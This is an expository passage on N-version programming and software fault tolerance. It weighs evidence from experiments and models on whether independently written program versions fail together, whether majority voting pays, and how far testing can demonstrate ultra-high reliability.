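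Some evidence suggests that negative dependence can occur. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in data from another experiment, where Knight and Ammann had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. In a follow-up to PODS, researchers switched individual faults on and off and found pairs that never caused a joint failure. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other only a correct 1 into a 0, so the two outputs were never wrong at once. Still, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a practical system before measuring it.

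Forced diversity can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make joint failures rarer than they would be under independence. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] cannot exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed 1-out-of-2 system is therefore at least as reliable as the average reliability of an all-A system and an all-B system.

Even when the individual versions are equally reliable, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two versions from the same method, so Littlewood and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say a mixed pair always does better. Suppose θA is 0.05 and 0.15 on two equal blocks of inputs, while θB is 0 and 0.2. Both methods average 0.1, but two A versions fail together with probability 0.0125 and a mixed pair with probability 0.015. The mixed pair does worse because method B concentrates its failures on the block that is already harder under method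 A.

The reliability of each method also matters. If method B produces much worse programs than method A, B's programs may fail so often, even on the inputs that A handles badly, that two A versions would be the better choice. Two inferior methods with very different weaknesses can also make a better pair than the two best methods. To choose a pair, a manager would need to know which inputs each method handles badly and how often those inputs occur in service. Littlewood and colleagues note that this information is usually missing.

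Littlewood and Miller proved that for certain systems that fail only when all their versions fail, the best plan is to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. They found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where forcing versions to use different methods can make the system less reliable. For example, suppose there are three methods and three blocks of inputs, each making up 1% of the total. A version written with any of the methods has a 90% chance of failing on each input in two of the blocks and never fails elsewhere, and each method has a different pair of hard blocks. If versions fail independently on any given input, a system with one version from each method fails on an average of 2.43% of inputs, compared with 1.94% when all three versions come from the same method.

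A single version fails on 1.8% of inputs. A majority vote among three versions written with the same method fails on 1.94%. With one version from each method, the vote fails on 2.43%, because each of the three blocks of inputs is hard for two of the versions. But in a 1-out-of-2 system, which fails only when both versions fail, using two of these methods instead of one halves the failure probability from 1.62% to 0.81%, because only one block is hard for both versions.

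### Contact between teams and errors in the specification

Both models treat each version as an independent random draw from a collection of possible programs. Eckhardt and Lee knew that few projects choose their teams at random. They used random drawing to describe what would happen if people repeated the whole exercise many times.

Even indirect contact between the teams breaks the assumption. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of one team finding a fault in the specification and the managers then sending a correction to every team. The correction could remove a fault from every version or, if it is mistaken, put the same fault into all of them. Either way, θ(x)² no longer gives the probability that two versions fail on x.

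The specification can have a similar effect. Once it is written, any error in it raises θ on the inputs it affects, and the formulas still hold. But someone deciding whether to start a project doesn't know what errors its specification will contain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification will be ambiguous about a certain input, and that half of the possible versions would get the input wrong if it is ambiguous and none would if it is clear. Each version then has a 5% chance of failing on that input, so two versions would both fail with probability 0.25% if their failures were independent. Because they share a specification, the actual probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times as high.

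Specification errors often survive testing. Bishop cites the KFK experiment, in which three teams each wrote a program to shut down a reactor. Specification faults accounted for only 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Excluding shared specification errors from an estimate of θ could therefore leave out much of what makes finished versions fail together.

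Eckhardt and Lee also assumed that inputs arrive independently. This assumption suits a reactor protection system, which may go months between emergencies. But a flight control computer reads nearly the same values many times a second, so one failure is likely to be followed immediately by another. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long stretch of operation, such as an entire flight, as a single input.

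### Average pairs and particular pairs

E[θ²] is an average over all the pairs of versions that teams might have written, but an engineer with two finished programs wants to know how likely those two are to fail together. Each finished program either fails or doesn't on any given input, so the programs themselves are no longer random. The probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance, which can be positive or negative for a particular pair.

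A particular pair of versions might never fail on the same input even though the average pair often does. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two coin tosses, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. In the 1986 experiment, some pairs never failed together, and in others one version failed whenever the other did. Both results are consistent with the model, which predicts only that dependence will be positive on average if difficulty varies between inputs and the versions are developed by the same method.

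The average failure probability can help a manager decide whether to commission a second version, but it can also hide part of the benefit. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, a second version only halves the average, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the upper limit on the failure probability that the manager can be 99% sure of falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This would happen if the better versions shared their few faults, while the additional faults in bad versions affected different inputs. The second version would then mainly protect against getting an unusually poor program.

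Calculating even the average for a real project requires estimating θ by running many versions on the same inputs, and few projects have more than two or three versions. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) applies both models to large collections of programs written by language models.

An engineer with only two versions can still test each one separately on different classes of input. Suppose each version fails on 10% of the inputs in a class that makes up 1% of all inputs, and never fails outside that class. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million. If their failures are independent only within the difficult class, both fail on 1% of that class, or 1 input in 10,000 overall. They may well fail together more often than this, because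 the class probably contains some inputs that are harder than others, which would make their failures positively dependent there too. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators use a calculation of this kind to limit the reliability that anyone may claim for the pair.

Measuring joint failures directly becomes impractical when the system has to be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

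## The case that careful development keeps common failures rare

Eckhardt and Lee showed why failures should coincide, but their model does not determine how often they do. If teams worked from a better specification and tested their programs harder, there might be few inputs on which several programs fail. Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, believed that N-version programming achieves this when people do it properly. They thought Knight and Leveson had left most of the method out of their experiment.

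### Independence as a goal of the process

By the late 1980s, Avizienis was describing N-version programming as a rigorous development process with its own rules. The teams work in isolation and take their questions to a coordinator. When one team finds a problem in the specification, the coordinator sends a revision to every team and checks that each has acted on it. The specification also sets *cross-check points*, where all the versions must produce intermediate results that the voter can compare. The critics saw independence as a target that a project approaches by following such rules, so they did not accept an experiment without the rules as evidence that the target was out of reach.

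The rules address weaknesses in specifications, which Bishop reports caused most of the common faults in the early experiments. In PODS, the reactor protection project, experienced programmers worked under good quality control, and comparison testing found no design mistakes in their programs. Every fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements.

Bishop also points out that dependence between failures matters only if most of the versions in a voting group contain faults. Six of the 27 programs in the 1986 experiment never failed. If fault-free programs are that scarce, only 13% of randomly chosen triples have a fault-free majority, compared with 98% if 11 programs in 12 are fault-free. Good quality control could therefore make the dispute over dependence largely irrelevant.

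### The objections and the 1990 reply

Avizienis and Lyu conjectured that rigorously applying their process would have removed most of the 1986 faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that nobody had tested this, and went through the alleged defects of their experiment one at a time.

Avizienis and Lyu complained that Knight and Leveson's programs came from a class project in which each student worked alone for one quarter. In their latest study at UCLA, two-person teams had earned a full research assistant's salary for twelve weeks over the summer. Knight and Leveson replied that all of these experiments had used students, and that they couldn't see how pay, the season or two extra weeks would make people's mistakes less alike. They agreed that professionals might produce different results, but thought students' errors and designs might well be more random, in which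 case professionals' programs could fail together more often.

Joseph objected that the students had followed no prescribed standards or methods, which he thought cast doubt on the quality of their programs. Knight and Leveson said that they had imposed no single method but had followed the approach in Avizienis's earlier papers, in which N people write N versions independently. The students' programs were far more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA studies that had published failure rates. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 for 18 versions that Kelly and Avizienis had run on 100 inputs, although those inputs may have been unusually hard. This comparison answers the charge of low quality, but it doesn't show whether a stricter process would have prevented the particular mistakes that several students made.

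The critics also thought that 200 acceptance inputs were far too few. Knight and Leveson had kept that test small on purpose, and the students had already tested their own programs. Kelly argued that versions contain related faults when nobody has tested them systematically. Knight and Leveson replied that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, however thorough the testing. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that caused the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this plausible because the people who write the tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

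Avizienis and Lyu considered the launch interceptor problem too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, and one student had solved it in 327 lines. The UCLA study used a 64-page specification, and its programs had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs in both studies were tiny by industrial standards, since a medium-sized industrial program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They had kept their specification short by leaving out everything about how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values.

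The UCLA researchers had acknowledged much of this themselves. They reported that programmers generally followed the specification's diagrams from top to bottom, and that part of the logic was "overspecified". Their recovery scheme repaired a failed version by giving it internal values from the others, so all the versions had to store the same variables. Versions that kept extra variables disagreed with the others, and the researchers proposed a rule against such variables. Cross-check points can thus reduce the diversity that the process is supposed to protect.

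Knight and Leveson also called the UCLA designs practically identical, and said it was no surprise that testing the programs against one another had revealed few identical faults. This goes too far, because a mistake shared by two of the six versions would still show up as a disagreement with the other four, and only a mistake in all six would go unnoticed.

The objections to the voting were weaker. Avizienis and Lyu wrote that the experiment represented 241 conditions with a single true-or-false value, but it compared all 241. Joseph's complaint about counting three-way disagreements as failures is irrelevant to whether the versions failed independently.

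### Counting faults and counting failures

Kelly wrote in 1989 that later work had shown the independence assumption "can hold" under best practice, and he cited the UCLA study. In that study, six teams each wrote an automatic aircraft landing program in a different programming language. Before acceptance, the researchers removed 82 faults, of which only one pair was identical. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, including another identical pair, and code inspection found six, all different. Bishop traces the common faults to an illegible passage in the specification and to a failure to act on a revision. The researchers then changed the procedure to prevent both problems.

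Two identical pairs among 93 faults is an encouraging result for the process. Avizienis and Lyu used this count to argue that "similar and time-coincident errors" were rare. But a count of faults can't establish that, because unrelated faults can cause coincident failures and shared ones may cause none. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA researchers had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. They also noticed that one pair in five faults is a much higher rate than one pair in 82. This is weak evidence, with only one pair in each group, but it suggests that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones.

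The study was also too small to settle the question, because the researchers ran the finished programs on only 1,000 simulated-use inputs. In 1986, all 27 launch interceptor programs together averaged only 1.3 coincident failures per 1,000 inputs. Even if the six UCLA programs had been just as dependent, the researchers would probably have seen no coincident failures.

Avizienis thought that experiments like the one in 1986 showed the dangers of a "premature preoccupation with numerical results". Knight and Leveson answered that nobody can assess independence without numbers. They found it odd that he considered it too early for measurements but not too early to use N-version programming in airliners.

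### The NASA programs, counted both ways

Avizienis also objected to calling the 1986 study an experiment, because the word implies that others can repeat it. Knight and Leveson replied that they had published their procedure and specification, and that a NASA group, which included John Kelly, had since reached the same conclusion with different programs.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) is based on 20 versions of an aerospace program from four universities. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on four triangular faces, and it must detect failed sensors and carry on without them. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that teams of two graduate students had ten weeks to write each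 version, and that the programs were then tested on 75 acceptance inputs, 1,196 certification inputs and 920,746 inputs that simulated operation.

This experiment was large enough to detect dependence. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, report that exactly two versions failed on 21,173 of the operational inputs, and three or more, up to a maximum of eight, failed on another 372. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 2,700 double failures and about 6 larger ones. Coincident failures were therefore about eight times as frequent as expected by chance, compared with ten times in 1986.

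Most of the double failures came from the two least reliable programs, one written at UCLA and the other at Illinois. These two failed together on roughly 20,000 inputs, whereas chance alone would have produced about 2,450. But the dependence extends beyond this pair. Among the seven versions that Walker and Caglayan classed as moderately reliable, at least two failed together on more than 350 inputs, compared with about one expected by chance.

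Walker and Caglayan tested pairs of versions to see whether the numbers of joint and separate failures were consistent with independence. In 14 pairs with dependent failures, the programmers had made related mistakes. In another 17 pairs, unrelated mistakes caused coincident failures.

One of the related mistakes concerned the checks for bad sensors. Each pair of faces provides a consistency check, six in all, and a single bad face can make the three checks that involve it fail. Five teams failed to handle inputs on which four checks fail, generally because they assumed this would never happen. On 180 inputs, this omission made at least four of the five programs fail together.

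The two least reliable programs, from Illinois and UCLA, both left an estimate unset after a system failure. Walker and Caglayan list them among the pairs whose dependent failures might come from a related mistake. But according to their breakdown, this mistake never made both programs fail on the same input. Most of the shared failures must therefore have occurred on inputs where the unset estimate made the Illinois program fail and a different fault, a wrongly initialised variable, made the UCLA program fail.

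A count of faults from the same project gives a much more favourable impression. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, system testing revealed 61 distinct faults in the 20 versions, and fewer than 12% of them showed any positive correlation. Most of the seven similar faults were trivial, and proper testing would have detected them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. These results support defenders of N-version programming, though sceptics can correctly reply that the finished programs failed together eight times as often as chance predicts. The two findings are compatible because the fault count includes each mistake only once, however many inputs it affects or programs it appears in, and includes mistakes that the programmers later removed, whereas the sceptics' figure is based on failures that remained after certification.

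The dependence substantially reduced the benefit of voting. Averaged over all possible triples, Walker and Caglayan's counts imply that a majority vote failed about 13 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100. (Published estimates of the actual gain vary widely, from 4 in Bishop's review to between 80 and 330 in the paper by Cai and colleagues.)

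### Two later projects

Lyu and a colleague ran another flight control project, with the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, using a revised version of the UCLA process. Bishop lists 15 versions and gives results for 12 of them. The teams asked an average of 11 questions each about their specification, compared with 150 for the NASA teams, whose questions overloaded the coordinators. After a first acceptance test, 7 of the 12 versions were fault-free, and after a second, 11 were. The researchers found only two similar faults, each in no more than two versions.

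After the first acceptance test, an average triple was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, and 58 times as reliable when the voting system could also correct errors inside a failing version. Bishop says that dependent failures still limited the gain, though he doesn't give the number of test inputs. After the second test, only one version had a known fault, so known faults could not cause coincident failures. This is an excellent result for reliability, but it can't show whether failures are independent, because that requires at least two programs that fail.

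Cai and his co-authors reused the NASA problem in 2002 with a corrected specification. Thirty-four teams, each of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had twelve weeks to write the program in C. After acceptance testing on about 1,200 inputs, the versions ran on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed, and the other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. There were 57 coincident failures, each involving two versions.

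Cai and colleagues did not test for independence, but their published counts allow a rough check. If the versions had failed independently at their observed individual rates, we would expect about 63 coincident failures in total, which is close to the 57 observed. Knight and Leveson's test would not have rejected independence on these counts.

The pairs differ considerably, which the total does not show. Cai and colleagues divided the inputs into seven classes according to which sensors had failed and when. The table gives the coincident failures for the three versions that failed often. One column of predictions uses only the overall failure rates, and the other assumes independence within each class.

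| Versions | Predicted from overall rates | Predicted within classes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 24 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 18 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected from their overall failure rates. Most of their failures occurred when a sensor failed during operation, and within each class of inputs they failed together about as often as expected by chance. This is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Version 29 failed only in a class of exceptional inputs, where version 22 seldom failed, so those two never failed together. But within that class, versions 29 and 34 failed together nearly twice as often as expected by chance. The positive and negative departures from chance happen to cancel in the total.

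Both pairs with coincident failures include version 34, whose programmers had hard-coded an intermediate result for one test case. Cai and colleagues noted its poor quality but kept it in the analysis to avoid making the method look better than it was. Without it, there would have been no coincident failures.

But they overstated the benefit of voting. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible triples and concluded that three versions were about 15,000 times as reliable as one. Every pair of versions belongs to 32 different triples, so each coincident failure defeats 32 triples, and the correct factor is about 450. They also give the average failure probability of a NASA version as 0.069, while the NASA failure counts imply about 0.005. The Hong Kong versions were therefore about 4 times as reliable as NASA's on average, not 50 times as the paper claims.

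### What the later studies support

The table sets the five studies side by side. "Not given" means that neither Bishop nor Knight and Leveson give a figure.

| Study | Versions | Simulated-use inputs | Coincident failures | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, 1986 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 1,255 | 126 |
| UCLA | 6 | 1,000 | not given | not given |
| NASA | 20 | 920,746 | 21,545 | about 2,700 |
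| Iowa–Rockwell | 12 analysed | not given | not given | not given |
| Hong Kong | 34 | 100,000 | 57 | 63 |

These results do not support the complaint about student programmers. The Hong Kong programmers were undergraduates taking a software engineering course, and they produced the fewest coincident failures of the three groups with published counts. Professionals might do better still, but none of these studies tested that.

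The critics had a stronger case about the specification and the rules for handling it. The NASA teams struggled with an early specification that contained errors, while both later projects had far fewer common faults. Cai and colleagues credit their stable specification, better training and a tighter protocol. But the Hong Kong project also differed from NASA's in its programming language, its team size and when its students had learned to program, so the specification's share of the improvement is unknown. Knight and Leveson had asked for controlled experiments that compared development methods on the same application, and none of these projects was designed that way.

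Testing makes individual versions more reliable. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, ran the NASA versions as they were before independent validation. Individual failure rates reached 64% and averaged about 29%. Five versions had the same rate, 58%, which suggests a shared fault. In the later operational runs, the average was about 0.5%. Those runs used different inputs and checked different outputs, but much of such a large drop must come from the work done in between. The validated versions still failed together eight times as often as expected by chance. Kelly was right that untested programs share faults, but these programs still shared faults after being tested on more than a thousand certification inputs.

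The choice of problem mattered less than it first appeared. The NASA program is mostly arithmetic and has little of the error masking that Bishop saw in the launch interceptor problem, yet its failures were almost as dependent. Walker and Caglayan also found that geographical separation, with different universities used for development and certification, did not significantly reduce related mistakes.

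Careful development can make coincident failures rarer without making the versions fail independently, so an engineer who multiplies the versions' failure rates may still overestimate the system's reliability.

How much this matters depends on how reliable the system has to be. Knight and Leveson noted that US regulators expected critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. The Hong Kong data can't support a claim nearly that strong, because even a version with no failures in 100,000 random inputs could have a true failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues point out that safety systems which act only when something else has gone wrong often have much lower reliability targets. For those systems, a large reduction in failures may be enough even if the versions' failures are still not independent.

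## The case that voting pays even when failures are correlated

*N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (Les Hatton, 1997) compared three ordinary versions with a single version built to a much higher standard for the same total price. Hatton accepted that the ordinary versions would fail together more often than if their failures were independent. He argued that a vote among them would still be more reliable than the single good version, and that this advantage would grow as reliability targets rose.

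### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Let p be the failure probability of an ordinary version. A vote among three such versions fails with probability p/g, where g is the gain from voting. A single version built with the same total budget fails with probability p/q, where q is the gain from extra care. Voting is more reliable whenever g is larger than q.

The 1986 experiment provides an estimate of g, because its 27 programs can form 2,925 different triples. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, give an average failure probability of 0.00003667 for a voted triple and 0.00069833 for a single version, so voting made failures 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the gain would have been more than 600. (van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, reports that Knight and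 Leveson themselves found a gain of 20 to 50 in a companion paper.)

The value of q depends on how much work the developer has already done. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded one program's failure probability as they removed its bugs. It fell from 0.98 to 0.0026 in the first two steps, a 377-fold improvement. The next three steps reduced it only to 0.00077, a further 3.4-fold improvement. At the start, a developer should spend the money on repairs. After the first two steps, voting would be a much better use of it if voting delivered a 19-fold gain.

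In their 2001 survey, Littlewood and colleagues explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In a large set of IBM problem reports, a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

In 2001, Lui Sha came to the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Sha found that a developer with limited time and money should almost always put everything into one version, even if faults in separate versions were uncorrelated. This can be true when extra effort makes a version much more reliable. Suppose one unit of effort produces a version with a failure probability of 0.01, and each further unit divides that probability by ten. If three one-unit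 versions fail independently, at least two fail together with probability 0.000298, while a single three-unit version fails with probability 0.0001. Whether Hatton or Sha is right about a given project therefore depends on how much more reliable further effort would make a single version.

Whether voting is worthwhile also depends on what the extra versions cost. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a project writes the requirements only once, however many versions it orders, but also has to pay to coordinate the teams and design the voter. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and the company considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

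Extra versions cost least when they already exist. Ilir Gashi, whose work van der Meulen summarises, studied bug reports for four commercial and open-source database servers. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. Bug reports don't show how often users run into each bug, so they can't provide a value for g, but they suggest that an organisation could get some protection by running two existing products side by side.

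### Whether the gain lasts as versions improve

Hatton's claim about high reliability targets holds only if the gain from voting keeps growing as the individual versions improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini tested this on the 1986 data by removing the worst programs one at a time to simulate a better development process. The table gives some of their results, with failures counted per million inputs.

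| Worst versions removed | Average single version | Average voted triple | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 31.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 122 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The gain from voting falls at first as versions are removed. Version 22 accounted for about half of all the failures, and at least 8,401 of its 9,656 failures affected no other version. Removing it halved the average failure rate of single versions but lowered the vote's failure rate much less, because voting had already masked most of those failures. After the first few removals, the gain rises well above its starting value, as Hatton would expect.

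The highest figures are based on very little data. With 15 versions removed, the published average implies that only four of the million inputs made two of the remaining twelve programs fail together. That is still far more than chance would produce, and if failures had been independent, the gain would have been greater than 10,000. So the gain from voting can rise even as the versions' failures get further from being independent.

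In the NASA experiment, however, voting helped less where the versions were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues divided the experiment's inputs into six groups according to the state of the simulated sensors. In the four groups where the average version failed on fewer than 1 input in 2,000, voting made failures only 2 to 5 times rarer. In the two groups with much higher failure rates, it made them 12 and 64 times rarer.

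Neither data set is a proper test of Hatton's claim. Removing the worst 1986 programs requires knowing how each one performed on a million inputs, and a better development process might not produce the same programs that this selection leaves. The NASA comparison uses the same programs and changes only the conditions they run in. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed for this purpose. Their preliminary modelling indicated that dependence could increase or decrease as versions improve, and they concluded that developers could not rely on several versions always being the cheaper choice. That is a fair objection to Hatton's general rule, but he may still be right about many projects.

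A simple model shows how the gain from voting can disappear. Each of three versions has faults of its own, which make it fail with probability a, independently of the others. All three also share a fault that makes them fail together with probability s. A single version then fails with probability about a + s, and the vote fails with probability about s + 3a². In the table below, s stays at 0.00001 while a falls as testing removes the unshared faults.

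| a | Single version | Voted triple | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00101 | 0.000013 | 78 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.00001 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 2 |

The single version improves fiftyfold from the first row to the last, while the voted system barely improves. If testing had instead reduced s to 0.000001 and left a at 0.001, the gain would have risen from 78 to about 250.

The effect of testing on the gain from voting therefore depends on which faults testing finds first. Ordinary testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, whether or not other versions share them. The shared faults in the 1986 programs were mostly obscure, so more ordinary testing might have left them in place. A simulation study that Littlewood and colleagues cite also found that dependence increased as testing made the versions more reliable. But if a shared fault causes frequent failures,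 testing will remove it early from every version and the gain from voting will grow.

### Thousands of contest programs

With 27 programs, removing the worst few leaves too little data to follow the gain very far. Meine van der Meulen obtained many more programs from Miguel Revilla, who ran the UVa Online Judge website at the University of Valladolid. Anyone can submit a program to one of the site's roughly 1,500 problems and receive a verdict such as "Correct" or "Wrong Answer". Revilla gave him more than 2.5 million submissions from all over the world.

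Van der Meulen analysed more than sixty of the problems. He used only each programmer's first submission, because later attempts tend to contain the same faults, and he left out programs that failed on every input. For most problems he ran the rest on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program he had selected as correct. He then calculated how often two programs drawn at random would both fail. To see how this changed with reliability, he removed the worst programs step by step, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had done with the 1986 data.

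Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. For reliable programs, a pair failed on average about 100 times less often than a single program. This is a large gain, but if two programs that each fail on 1 input in 10,000 did so independently, the gain would be 10,000. Van der Meulen concluded that faults become more correlated as programs become more reliable. (In another set of experiments he describes, researchers planted faults in existing programs, and pairs of the resulting programs were generally 10 to 100 times more reliable than single ones.)

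These gains are for 1-out-of-2 systems. A majority vote among three of the same programs would usually gain less, because it can fail when any two of the three fail on the same input.

van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, looked closely at 36,123 programs written to a single specification. Van der Meulen's thesis gives details for one such problem, known as 3n+1, which concerns the sequences of numbers that a simple arithmetical rule produces. Of 13,575 authors, 8,069 got it wrong on their first attempt. Their programs fell into 1,012 groups according to how they behaved, but only a few of the groups were common, and a few bugs largely determined which inputs were difficult.

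Resubmissions for the same problem provide some evidence that the faults left until last are the hard ones. When a program contained two faults, 46% of resubmissions left its behaviour unchanged, compared with 65% when only one fault remained. Only 1.9% of resubmissions added a fault.

Writing the second program in a different language helped only a little. Van der Meulen compared programs in C, C++ and Pascal and found just one striking difference in the mistakes people made. Pascal programmers almost never made mistakes in loops that count from one number to another, while C and C++ programmers got such loops wrong in many ways. The three languages are closely related, so less similar languages might have helped more.

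Contest programs are small, and their programmers debug them in an unusual way, using only a short verdict from the website. Nobody controlled who took part or how they worked. But the study covers many kinds of problem and far more programs than any of the university experiments, so it is the best evidence from this period that an average pair of programs is much more reliable than an average single program.

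### Failure rates too low to measure

Researchers measured all these gains in programs whose failures were frequent enough to count. Butler and Finelli argued that counting failures cannot demonstrate the benefit of several versions for systems where a failure would kill people, because the required failure rates are too low.

If a system is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, and its failure rate is constant, it will run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. A tester running one copy should therefore expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and ten thousand copies to about 114 years.

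Testers would need to observe three failures to distinguish a system that meets this target from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. With ten thousand copies running at once, observing three failures would take an average of 342 years.

A developer also can't get around this by extrapolating from the rate at which repairs improve a program. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to Nagel and Skrivan's data and estimated that the program would reach the required level after about 17 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these would take about 22 billion test inputs. Running them would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in service and the tests ran a thousand times faster than that.

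Several versions appear to offer a way out, because each version needs only a failure rate that people can measure. Butler and Finelli take three versions that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 200. (They give a looser upper limit of 1 in 100.)

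Narrowing that range requires knowing how often pairs of versions fail together. The formula for the vote's failure probability adds up the joint failure rates of the pairs, so each rate must be below the target for the whole system. Measuring these rates is as hard as measuring the whole system's reliability directly. An experiment on less reliable programs can disprove independence for those programs, but it cannot establish independence, or any particular degree of dependence, when joint failures are too rare to observe.

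Butler and Finelli expected engineers to keep using several versions in such systems, and did not conclude that the method was useless. They thought the choice between it and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, would have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Hatton's recommendation faces the same difficulty, because he saw the greatest benefit where failure is most costly, and nobody can measure the gain from voting at the failure rates such systems require.

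### An average gain and one set of versions

A project gets only one set of versions, so its gain may be very different from the average. Bishop reports that between 60% and 80% of the NASA triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode. About one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less, so a project with one of those triples would pay for three programs and get little more reliability than one would provide.

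The average gain can be large even when the faulty versions do not differ at all. Suppose one programmer in a hundred makes a certain mistake, which causes failures on 1% of inputs, and nobody makes any other. The average program then fails on 1 input in 10,000. Only 1 pair in 10,000 has the mistake in both programs, so the average pair fails on 1 input in a million, 100 times less often. Yet no individual pair becomes 100 times more reliable. Almost all pairs contain at least one perfect program, and the rare pair with two faulty programs is no more reliable than either program alone.

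In this example, the second program protects against a bad first one. Much of the gain in the 1986 experiment seems to come from the same kind of protection. Figures published by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini imply that the most reliable version in each triple would fail on about 45 inputs in a million on average, compared with 37 for the vote. Voting therefore did only slightly better than always picking the best version, but it didn't require knowing which version was best.

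The average gain is therefore a reasonable guide for someone who can't tell the good versions from the bad, or for an organisation that builds many such systems and cares about the total number of failures. It can't justify a claim about the reliability of one finished system, because the owner doesn't know whether that system's versions share a fault.

If the reliability target is modest, the owner can test the assembled system without estimating how dependent its versions are. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that about 46,000 give the same confidence for once in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. By the same calculation, showing that a particular triple is at least as reliable as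 the 1986 average would take about 125,000 inputs without a failure and an oracle to check every output.

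## What agreement between programs proves when the right answer is unknown

Working out the correct outputs for 125,000 test inputs by hand takes far more work than running the tests. Comparison testing avoids most of that work, but it is less reliable the more often the versions agree on a wrong answer.

### The case for it, and a blind spot

Knight's 1987 report includes a study of comparison testing that he wrote with Susan Brilliant. They observed that most research on testing dealt with choosing inputs and assumed that somebody would know the right outputs. Even automated tools needed a tester to supply the expected results. If testers instead compare the outputs of two versions, a machine can generate inputs and run as many tests as time allows. Brilliant and Knight thought the savings would probably exceed the cost of a second version, even one written only for testing.

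Several projects had already tested programs by comparing them with each other. In one, led by Ramamoorthy, Babcock and Wilcox and the University of California at Berkeley each wrote a reactor protection program. If the two outputs agreed within a set tolerance, the researchers assumed they were right. Gmeiner and Voges compared their reactor programs after finishing all other checks and found 18 more errors, about 14% of all they detected. The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap software skipped testing individual modules because they considered each version the most demanding test of the other.

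Gmeiner and Voges's result shows that comparing outputs can find faults that other methods miss, but it doesn't show what comparison itself misses. Ramamoorthy's project can't show that either. Knight and Leveson criticised two projects, Ramamoorthy's and an earlier one by Dahll and Lahti, for never checking agreed outputs in any other way.

Sperry, which built an automatic landing system with two versions, was more cautious. Its designers worried about common faults, so comparing the versions was only one part of their validation. The problem reports from development showed no common design or coding errors. This is better evidence than a record of agreement, because the other checks had some chance of exposing a shared mistake.

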